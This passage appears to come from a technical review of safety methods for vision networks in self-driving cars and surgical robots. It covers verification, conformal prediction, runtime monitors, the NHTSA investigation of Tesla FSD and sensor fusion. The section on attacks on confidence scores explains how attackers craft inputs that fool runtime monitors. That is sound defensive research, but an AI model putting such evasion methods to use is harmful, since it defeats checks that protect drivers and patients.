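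Proofs are also slow. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each image in those tests and still ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 tasks. That is too slow to check every frame in a car that processes ten a second, so this kind of verification has to happen before the car is on the road, on images chosen in advance.

The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produces it. In the main track, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. However, ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and a false proof would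 be hard to catch on this one because it contains few known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually output proofs that separate software can check.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing needs no access to a network's internal calculations, so it works for networks that are too large or complicated for bound propagation. The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of that answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change smaller than

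R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

An attack of length d shifts all the noisy copies by d. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of the top answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raises that of the runner-up to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). These two probabilities are equal when d = R, so the top answer remains the most probable under any attack shorter than R.

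With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. A change of this length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel image, alters each value by 1.16/√150,528, or 0.003, which is about three quarters of one brightness step out of 255. An attacker could instead concentrate the change on a few pixels, but the radius is too small to cover a typical sticker. If a sticker covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes every value by half the brightness range, the change has a length of 43, which is 37 times the certified radius.

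More noise increases R but hides more of the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise is typically half the difference between black and white, and the network still has to recognise the object in 99% of the copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images for changes of length 0.5.

The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of overstating it. At ten frames a second, the same procedure would take a million network evaluations a second for each camera.

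### Fog is not a small change, and "pedestrian" has no formula

Like the attacks on RobustBench, most certificates cover only faint changes to pixels. If fog with a brightness of 0.8 lets through half the light from a dark patch of road with a brightness of 0.3, the camera records 0.55. That is a change of 64 brightness steps, while the certificates for CIFAR-10 cover changes of two or eight steps. Raising the limit, ε, until it includes fog doesn't work. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) that a limit wide enough to include a night-time version of an image also includes images that no camera could record. Failing on those images doesn't make a network less safe.

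A more basic difficulty is that a certified answer can still be wrong, because a certificate only guarantees that the answer stays the same when the input changes within a set limit. A network that ignores its input and always reports "no pedestrian" could be certified for changes of any size. To prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, an engineer would need a mathematical description of every image that contains one, including people in costumes, carrying ladders or half hidden by a van. Nobody has written such a description, and if one existed, there would be little need to learn the detector from examples.

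Rueß and Burton attribute this specification problem to what they call an open context, an environment that nobody can describe fully enough to define the right behaviour in every situation. Engineers do not know about some situations when they design the system, and the environment also changes afterwards. The inside of a patient's body is also an open context, since scarring and inflammation alter how a duct looks and what surrounds it.

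One workaround replaces the missing definition with a second network. A VNN-COMP benchmark includes a generator that draws a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, followed by a network that estimates the distance from the image. A verifier must show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance across a range of distances and surroundings. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the benchmark's 21 properties and refuted 12. However, the proofs don't cover vehicles that the generator never learned to draw.

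### Proofs about controllers and braking

Specifications are much easier to write for a controller whose inputs are distances, speeds and angles. The aircraft networks in VNN-COMP take five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and recommend a turn, so engineers can state exactly which recommendations are acceptable in which situations. The original checks of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers proved or disproved all 186 properties within the limit of 116 seconds per property.

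For the quadrotor, the properties concern stability, meaning that the controller brings the aircraft back towards its target from any state in a given region. The proof covers the closed loop, but it models the quadrotor's motion with a small neural network trained to imitate simplified, two-dimensional flight, so it doesn't cover a real quadrotor that moves differently.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, was a new benchmark in 2026. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the benchmark's 50 properties and refuted 16, while two other verifiers each proved 32 and refuted 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property must have received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised neither side, probably because the counterexample was so close to the limit that rounding decided the outcome. They allow an error of 0.0001 in a network's output.

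Rueß and Burton apply the same idea to a whole function of the car. Let S be the set of states known to be safe, and EB the emergency braking system. The property to prove is

EB(S) ⊆ S

which means that braking from a safe state never leads to an unsafe one. For example, a car at speed v that can brake at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Define a state as safe if the distance d to a stationary obstacle is at least that long. During braking, d shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance also shrinks at the rate v. If d is long enough when braking begins, it therefore stays long enough until the car stops.

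This proof needs no definition of a pedestrian, but it assumes d is correct. If the detector misses the cyclist, the system has no correct value for d and never starts to brake. Similarly, an engineer could prove that a surgical robot keeps its instrument outside a zone marked in coordinates, but a recognition network or a surgeon first has to mark the zone correctly.

### Rotation, brightness and weather as a single number

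Researchers can describe a disturbance with one physical quantity and prove a property for its whole range, instead of allowing every pixel to change independently. Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues did this in 2020 for disturbances such as changes in brightness and contrast. VNN-COMP has a benchmark of indoor scenes in which the camera turns or shifts slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties and refuted 6, but typical movements are 0.00025 degrees or a hundredth of a millimetre. In images 56 pixels wide, a rotation of that size moves the scene by far less than a pixel.

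Ghalan and colleagues attempted something closer to real driving. They trained four small networks to steer a simulated car at 20 miles an hour in CARLA, using only a camera image. On a highway and on an urban arterial road, one network learned from clear conditions alone and another also from fog, night and low sun. The researchers then recorded the clear and the disturbed image from exactly the same positions along each road, and defined a family of blends

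x(s) = x_clear + s (x_disturbed − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

A verifier calculated bounds on how far the steering could move for any strength s. To tighten these bounds, the researchers divided the range of s into 16 pieces at every position. With only four pieces, one bound was 7% above the permitted error.

They derived that permitted error from the width of the lane. The car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. At speed v and with a distance L between its axles, a constant steering error Δδ (in radians) moves it sideways in T seconds by

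v²T²Δδ / (2L)

With L = 3.0 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the car's spare room. The researchers chose T to match the steering errors at which cars left the lane on the highway, and kept the same value for the arterial road. They issued a certificate if the average steering error over the route stayed within this limit for every possible combination of strengths along the way.

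The certification results matched the simulated drives in 10 of 12 cases, excluding the clear condition, where the certificate is trivial. In the other two cases, the network trained on all conditions stayed in its lane on the arterial road in fog and at night but received no certificate. The certificate is a stricter test than the drive because the proof allows the fog to vary arbitrarily in density from one position to the next, always pushing the steering in the same direction, while the simulator's fog is uniform.

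In two of the matches, the errors behind the verifier's result can't explain why the car left its lane. On the arterial road, the network trained only on clear images left its lane on every lap in fog and in low sun. The verifier issued no certificate for either condition because the steering error exceeded the limit at weaker strengths, around 0.41 for fog and 0.60 for low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failures to these errors, but the car drove at full strength, where its average steering error was only 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun.

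A likelier reason is that the average hides short, large errors. If the steering error were five times the limit at 20 of the 133 recorded positions on the arterial road and zero elsewhere, the average would be 0.75 of the limit. The network could earn a certificate, although the car would leave its lane in less than a second. The researchers tried judging each network by its single worst frame, but that rejected networks that drove well. The recorded images also show the road only from positions along the intended route, not what the camera would record once the car started to drift. A certificate therefore does not prove that the car stays in its lane, even if the mathematical bound on the average is sound.

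The blends also only approximate real weather. Suppose the full fog lets through 50% of the light from an object 20 metres away and 25% from one at 40 metres. A half-strength blend lets through 75% and 62.5%, whereas real fog that lets through 75% at 20 metres would let through only 56% at 40. A blend of day and night looks like a double exposure, with headlights half on under a midday sky, rather than like dusk. The researchers had good reason to avoid a formula, though. The one they first tried for fog reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulated fog. They left out rain because blending two fixed images can't reproduce its random streaks.

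The low speed also makes the task easier, because the permitted steering error is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. With the same T, the limit at 60 miles an hour would be about 0.09 degrees, a ninth of the limit in these tests.

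## Can a system tell when its own output should not be trusted?

A certificate covers images that engineers chose before the drive. On the road, a car also needs to detect when its network is handling the current frame badly, so that it can slow down or alert a driver. Most networks give each output a confidence score, and a runtime monitor can raise an alarm when that score is low. This works only if confidence falls when errors become likely, but it may stay high in fog or glare.

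### Confidence and calibration

A classifier computes a score z for each class and usually converts the scores into confidences with a formula called softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The softmax formula converts scores of 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "no pedestrian" into confidences of 95% and 5%. It ensures that the confidences are positive and add up to 1, but not that answers given with 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time.

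A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence level, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose a detector reports 10,000 objects, 9,000 with an average confidence of 99% and 1,000 with an average of 70%. If 97% of the first group are correct, 270 are wrong, three times the 90 expected at 99% confidence. If 60% of the second group are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 2 percentage points for the first group and 10 for the second. Weighted by the number of reports in each group, the average gap is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 percentage points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

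Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks were often overconfident, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling helped. It divides every score by a number T, chosen on held-out data, before applying softmax. With scores of 4 and 1, setting T = 2 lowers the confidence from 95% to 82%. On photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut one network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

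The correction fits the data used to choose T. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed that networks calibrated on clean images became more miscalibrated as corruption worsened.

Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not help a monitor catch errors. A network that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is calibrated, but a monitor can't use that confidence to tell the errors from the correct answers. If a detector misses a cyclist entirely, it may also produce no box for her, which leaves the monitor with no confidence score to check.

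### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. Suppose five networks give a pedestrian probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.15 and 0.10. Their average is 0.6, the same as if all five had answered 0.6, but the strong disagreement suggests that the training data did not settle the matter. A common measure of it is

disagreement = H(average p) − average of H(p)

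where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even chance between two. The five conflicting networks have a disagreement of 0.51 bits, and five that all answer 0.6 have none.

Five networks need about five times the computation of one. A car that processes ten frames a second has 100 milliseconds for each frame. A network that takes 30 milliseconds fits easily, but five run in sequence take 150. Developers can run the networks in parallel on more hardware or have them share their early layers, though sharing layers makes their errors more alike.

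Ovadia and colleagues found that, of the methods they compared, ensembles held up best on corrupted inputs, and that a handful of members gave most of the benefit. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, as when all five of Vassilev and colleagues' detectors missed the same stop sign.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can instead check whether an input resembles the training data. One method, published by Kimin Lee and colleagues in 2018, uses the features h that a network computes just before its final scores. For each class, it stores the average feature vector μ and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The distance of a new input from that class is

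d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

and the monitor raises an alarm if even the nearest class is too far away. With 512 features, this takes roughly a quarter of a million multiplications per class, very few compared with the billions in a typical image network. Other monitors train a second network to compress and rebuild the image, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of unfamiliarity.

A network's features can fail to distinguish new kinds of objects from familiar ones, because the network learned them to separate the classes it knows. An animal it has never seen may produce much the same features as a dog. Models that estimate how probable an image is don't reliably detect new kinds of objects either. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

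An unfamiliar input also does not necessarily cause an error, and errors can occur on familiar inputs. For example, a new advertisement on a bus may be harmless even if it is unlike anything in the training data, while a network can miss a cyclist on an ordinary street.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, turns a network's confidences into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming anything about the network. With a 1% error target, the set leaves out the correct answer at most 1% of the time on average.

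1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly, such as 1 minus the network's confidence in that label.
2. Take n = 999 labelled cases that played no part in training, and compute the score of each case's true label.
3. Sort the 999 scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − 0.01) = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 as the threshold q. If this formula gives a fraction, round it up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most q.

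Suppose q is 0.95, so the set includes every label with a confidence of at least 5%. A surgical network may give a piece of tissue a 60% chance of being the duct to cut, a 37% chance of being the duct to preserve and a 3% chance of being an artery. The set then contains both ducts, so a robot that needs a single answer should not cut.

The guarantee follows from ranking the score of the new input's true label among the 999 calibration scores. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 1,000. (Ties only make the method more cautious.) The set includes the true label if its score is no higher than the 990th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most 989 calibration scores are smaller, which corresponds to ranks 1 to 990. The probability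 of including the true label is therefore 990/1,000, or 99%.

This 99% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs. With any one set of 999 cases, the true error rate typically lies between about 0.7% and 1.3%. The number of cases also limits how strict the target can be. A target of one error in a billion needs at least 999,999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, and the prediction set has to include every label.

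Exchangeability is hard to achieve for a car or a surgical robot. Summer recordings are not exchangeable with a winter drive, nor are videos from one hospital exchangeable with videos from another. Neighbouring video frames are so similar that 999 frames from one operation contain far less information than 999 frames from different operations.

### Fog inside a 1% average

Even when the condition holds, errors can concentrate where they do the most harm. Suppose 95% of frames are clear and the prediction set misses the true label in 0.5% of them, while 5% are foggy and it misses the true label in 10.5%. The overall rate is

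0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 0.475% + 0.525% = 1%

The method has met its target exactly, but misses are 21 times as frequent in fog, where more than half of them occur.

Group-wise conformal prediction, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate threshold for each condition, so it needs enough calibration cases of each. If 5% of the 999 calibration cases are foggy, there are about 50. For a 1% error target, the threshold is the foggy-case score at rank 51 × 0.99, rounded up to 51. There is no 51st score, so the method has to include every label whenever there is fog. Meeting the target with a usable threshold takes at least 99 foggy cases, or roughly 2,000 cases in all if 5% are foggy.

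Five kinds of weather, four kinds of light and six kinds of road user make 120 groups, which require at least 11,880 cases, and cases for the rarest groups are the hardest to collect. The car also has to identify which group it is in, so a monitor that fails to detect fog will apply the clear-weather threshold. Splitting the groups more finely doesn't solve this. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input and still give usefully small sets.

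Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès in 2021, handles changing conditions by adjusting the error setting a after each prediction:

a_next = a + γ(0.01 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.005, one miss lowers the setting from 0.01 to 0.00505, which makes the next sets larger. It takes 99 correct predictions to undo the change. Over time, the average miss rate approaches 1% no matter how the data change. After 36,000 frames, or an hour of driving, it is at most about 1.6%.

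The method requires checking whether each prediction was right. This is practical for predicting where another car will be in two seconds, because the system can then observe the car's actual position. In 2023, Anushri Dixit and colleagues used the method in a simulation to help a drone avoid a flying frisbee. Checking is much harder for detection, since a car that overlooked a cyclist may never register the error, and nobody labels tissue during an operation. The correction also comes only after a miss, so a system can make several dangerous misses at the start of a fog bank and still have a good long-run average.

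### False alarms in driving and surgery

A monitor's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags every frame would catch every error. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95% of dangerous frames and 1% of harmless ones. In an hour of video at 10 frames per second, it flags three or four dangerous frames and about 360 harmless ones, so 99% of its alarms are false. Requiring ten flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm would remove many of these, but it would also delay every real warning by about a second.

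Recognizing untrustworthy output is difficult on real road images. The Fishyscapes benchmark, by Hermann Blum and colleagues, includes photographs of roads with small unexpected obstacles. A monitor based on softmax confidence has to flag about 45% of the ordinary pixels to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. By 2023, a method by Yuyuan Liu and colleagues, which trains on images with foreign objects pasted in, had reduced this to between 2 and 3%, but that still leaves around 50,000 wrongly flagged pixels in an image of two million. A car would have to group the flagged pixels into objects and track those objects over time before it could brake for one.

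Results have been better in simulated driving. In 2024, Ruben Grewal and colleagues tested monitors on a car that steered itself around simulated tracks. Ensembles of even a fairly small number of networks detected most failures several seconds in advance, with no false alarms. The tracks were simple and repetitive compared with a city, so a monitor that raised no false alarms there could still raise many in traffic.

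There is less evidence for surgery. SAGES, a surgical society, organised a competition on 1,000 videos of gallbladder removals, in which networks judged whether the surgeon had exposed the anatomy well enough to cut safely. The organisers reported in 2025 that teams had reduced calibration error by more than 80% compared with the previous state of the art. Surgeons often disagree on these judgements, so realistic confidence estimates are valuable. But calibration error doesn't measure how often an alarm would interrupt an operation. If software checked the video once a second for 45 minutes, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 27 false alarms.

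A monitor by Mohammad Samin Yasar and Homa Alemzadeh (2020) checked a surgical robot's motion data for unsafe events. Its F1 score was 0.88 for accidental and malicious faults and 0.76 for human errors. These scores imply roughly 27 mistakes (missed events plus false alarms) for every 100 faults it detected correctly, and roughly 63 for every 100 human errors.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

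Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) system steers, brakes and accelerates using only cameras, while a driver supervises. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough. If that software fails or warns too late, the driver may not know to take over in time.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. A Tesla killed a pedestrian in one crash, and another involved a reported injury.

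On 18 March 2026, the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Six more recent incidents are under review. The alleged defect, described in 2024 as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, is now more specifically the system's failure to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver.

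In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A car at 60 miles an hour needs about 77 metres to stop on a dry road if the driver reacts within one second, according to Vassilev and colleagues' stopping formula. At that speed, the car covers 77 metres in just under three seconds, so a driver who is warned less than that long before impact can't avoid hitting a stationary vehicle by braking alone.

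Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after submitting its report on the crash to the regulator. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated software, and in March it did not yet know which cars had the update.

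Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Using the sensor's raw counts could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. But it can't recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum value, and it wouldn't remove fog or dust from the air.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks for test results on this feature and for much of the data needed to judge a monitor. The 24 requests cover how often the software missed poor visibility or reported it falsely, where Tesla set the alarm thresholds, and how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction and alert the driver. NHTSA also asks whether changes meant to reduce false braking made the software miss more real hazards, and why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to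 yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A less noticeable alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also overlook real warnings.

Another request concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted after NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss, but Electrek had not seen it and was guessing from the title. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice and ordinary radar added more noise than information.

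Tesla had until 12 August to answer, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it more time for some of the answers. On 21 November, Tesla announced the first release of FSD version 15, with "25x better handling of safety critical cases". Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes in which Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather, but also less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in faster driving modes. The 25-fold figure is Tesla's own and covers safety-critical cases in general, so it does not show whether visibility warnings now come in time.

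Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the investigation was still under way after mid-October. As of early December 2026, the regulator does not appear to have closed it or obtained a recall. The regulator has so far raised concerns but has not ruled that the cars are defective.

Nine crashes also can't be turned into a crash rate without mileage, which the regulator has asked Tesla to provide by month for each driving mode. The regulator believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The documents do establish that late and missing warnings are a problem on public roads as well as in simulators.

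### Attacks on the confidence score

An attacker can use the same gradients that produce a wrong answer to raise a network's confidence in it. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 150,528 inputs, changing every value by 0.0066 brings the sum from 10 down to about zero, where the confidence is near 50% and a monitor would probably raise an alarm. Doubling the change to 0.0133, still less than four brightness steps out of 255, brings the sum to −10. The classifier is then wrong with a confidence of 99.995%, and a monitor that looks for low confidence would not raise an alarm.

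Other monitors are open to the same approach. If u(x) is the monitor's alarm score, the attacker looks for a small change δ that maximises

L(x + δ, y) − λ u(x + δ)

where λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding the alarm. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting attacked images by designing attacks with the detector in mind. Conformal prediction gives no protection here either, since an attacked image is not exchangeable with the calibration images.

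An attacker may also change a network's confidence without changing its answers. Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that small changes to images could lower a network's confidence in correct answers and raise it in wrong ones, leaving its accuracy the same. An accuracy test would not reveal this attack, but a monitor that relied on confidence would trust frames the network had misread. An attacker could also use this method to disrupt a service by triggering false alarms. If a robotaxi pulled over at each alarm, the attacker could make it stop at any time.

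## Can the rest of the system contain an error or an intrusion?

An alarm prevents harm only if another part of the system acts on it, and some errors never trigger one. Developers therefore add safeguards, such as a second sensor, a simple controller that can override the network, limits on movement, checks on commands, and a way to stop or hand control to a person. These help only if they keep working when the network fails.

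### Two sensors with a shared weakness

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object one time in a million. If 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that defeats both, the joint rate is

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 20,000. The small shared part makes joint misses 50 times as frequent. Removing all the independent misses would barely help, because the shared part alone accounts for nearly the whole figure.

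In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several parts of a system fail together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives two examples. Radar and lidar software can both have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from the background, and a slippery road can disable both a car's steering control and the emergency stop meant as its backup. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds calibration errors, which shift a sensor's readings in space while the sensor appears to work normally. According to *GURU* (2026), the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear controls is software faults shared by identical copies of a program, and the established defence is to use different designs.

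Different designs may not be different enough. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers with increasingly different data, structures and starting weights. Even the errors of the most different networks had a correlation of about 0.60. Two networks that each have an error rate p and whose errors have a correlation ρ are both wrong with probability

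p² + ρp(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.60, this is 0.0006, so the second network would catch only 40% of the first one's errors. The experiments used small pictures of characters and objects, and the correlation could be different for much rarer errors. Training the networks to make different mistakes reduced the average correlation to zero but made each network less accurate. Giving them different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but their errors were still far from independent.

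Assuming independence is tempting because it greatly reduces the number of test cases needed. To show with 95% confidence that joint misses are rarer than one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million test cases without a joint miss. If the developer can assume independence, each sensor needs only about 3,700 cases without a miss.

### Camera and radar under attack

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five published networks that combine camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth. They ran black-box attacks on recordings of real drives, disturbing one sensor at a time. They altered the camera images with seven kinds of blur and the distortion from an extra lens, and the radar data by changing distances, removing points and adding false ones.

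| Disturbance | Fall in detection score | Rise in depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Mild vertical motion blur | 14–20% | 37–251% |
| Strong vertical motion blur | 25% | 116–412% |
| Extra lens, strongest setting | 23–26% | 71–280% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 4–8% | 13–21% |
| 70% of radar points removed | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% more radar points, all false | 2–7% | 1–2% |

A working radar did little to make up for a blurred camera. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the networks relying mainly on the camera. In object detection, the camera usually proposes the objects, and the network keeps only the radar points that match a proposal. This filters out false radar points, but it also prevents the radar from restoring an object the camera has missed. The good results under radar attack and the poor ones under camera attack therefore have largely the same cause.

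The 25% fall in detection probably understates the damage. Under every strong blur, both detectors' scores levelled off at nearly the same value. The blur affected only the front camera, so the remaining score may come mostly from the car's other cameras, and the car may detect little in the view ahead. The radar attacks changed a percentage of all points. An attacker who removed every reflection from one particular car might do more harm than the average results indicate.

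Zhou and colleagues propose that a fusion network should estimate how reliable each sensor is and rely more on the more reliable ones, but they have not built or tested such a system.

### Correcting a false distance

A related idea has worked on a small scale. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, use lidar to check the distance d that a depth camera reports. If ℓ is the lidar distance, a simplified version of their method calculates

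w = (|d − ℓ| − τ₁) / (τ₂ − τ₁), limited to between 0 and 1

output = (1 − w)d + w × repaired distance

The system keeps the camera reading when the sensors differ by less than τ₁ and replaces it with a repaired distance when they differ by more than τ₂. To produce the repaired distance, a model forecasts the next readings and a tiny network corrects the camera's value. The lidar on the test car was too coarse to replace the camera directly.

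Tsai and colleagues report up to 35% lower error under strong corruption than the forecasting model alone, and 28% lower error than a conventional filter that combines successive readings. They also tested a small indoor car driving towards stop signs. In the attack, a patch hid at least 90% of the sign for up to three seconds. The car stopped in time at 30 of 30 signs without the attack, 5 of 30 with it, and 24 of 30 with the attack and the correction. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the attack lasted the full three seconds, longer than the forecast could cover. Elsewhere, the paper describes ten runs with two stops each, which would make 20 stops, not 30.

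The method also depends on the sensors disagreeing. If a disturbance shifts both distances equally, w stays at zero and the false reading reaches the brakes.

### A simple controller that can overrule the network

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, lets a system use a controller that nobody can fully verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch early enough for the safe controller to recover from the current state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of protection where engineers can't verify the whole learned system in advance.

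Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply the idea to driving. A conventional lidar program looks for obstacles alongside the learned system and brakes if the learned system misses one. The program is simple enough for the researchers to prove that it detects any obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the program. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the guarantee covers an obstacle 0.8 metres high from 60 metres away, and one 0.4 metres high from only 20 metres. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 60 metres from 60 miles an hour, but within 20 metres only from about 35, even if it reacts instantly. The proof therefore sets a speed limit that depends on the smallest obstacle the car must avoid.

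The guarantee assumes that the lidar works correctly and that obstacles are either stationary or vehicles moving away from the car. This makes it useful on a motorway, but it doesn't cover a cyclist crossing the road or the lidar attacks that hide objects.

An earlier version of the safety program braked for obstacles in any lane. Bansal and colleagues reduced this unnecessary braking by letting the program use the learned system's estimate of the lane. This change raises the crash risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together. In a hypothetical case, a lane error alone causes a crash 20% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time without safety braking, and a lane error disables the safety braking half the time. If both errors occur, the crash risk is 60% with no safety program, 20% with the earlier version and 40% with the new one.

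Bansal and colleagues treat the two functions as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their simulation, one network performs both functions using the same sensor data, so glare could plausibly impair both at once.

A safety filter is similar to Simplex, but it changes each unsafe command as little as possible instead of switching controllers. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that such filters can chatter, meaning that they alternate rapidly between commands. With Simplex, if engineers can certify recovery from only a small set of states, the safe controller takes over often and the learned one contributes little. Jäger and colleagues' version of Simplex chooses among several safe controllers to enlarge that set, and it kept a mobile robot safe when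 they introduced faults.

### How far behind is far enough?

For following another car, the safety rule can be a single formula. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. It can't ensure that other drivers never hit the car. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum following distance as

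d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the following car's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the response time. The rule is based on the worst case, in which the following car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at only b, while the car ahead brakes at its maximum rate B.

For two cars at 20 m/s (45 miles an hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², the distance is

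10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

If the sensor overestimates distance by 10%, a measured gap of 40.4 metres is really 36.7 metres. In the worst case, the following car runs out of room 3.7 metres before it can stop and hits the car ahead at about 12 miles an hour. A 10% error in speed matters more. If the sensor reads the speed of the car ahead as 22 m/s instead of 20, the formula gives a gap of 35.1 metres, which is 5.3 metres too short.

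The choice of braking rate matters even more. If the following car can brake at only 3 m/s² because the road is wet where it is driving, it needs almost 59 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes formal proofs that cars following the rules avoid collisions, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. But these proofs assume that the measurements and braking rates are correct.

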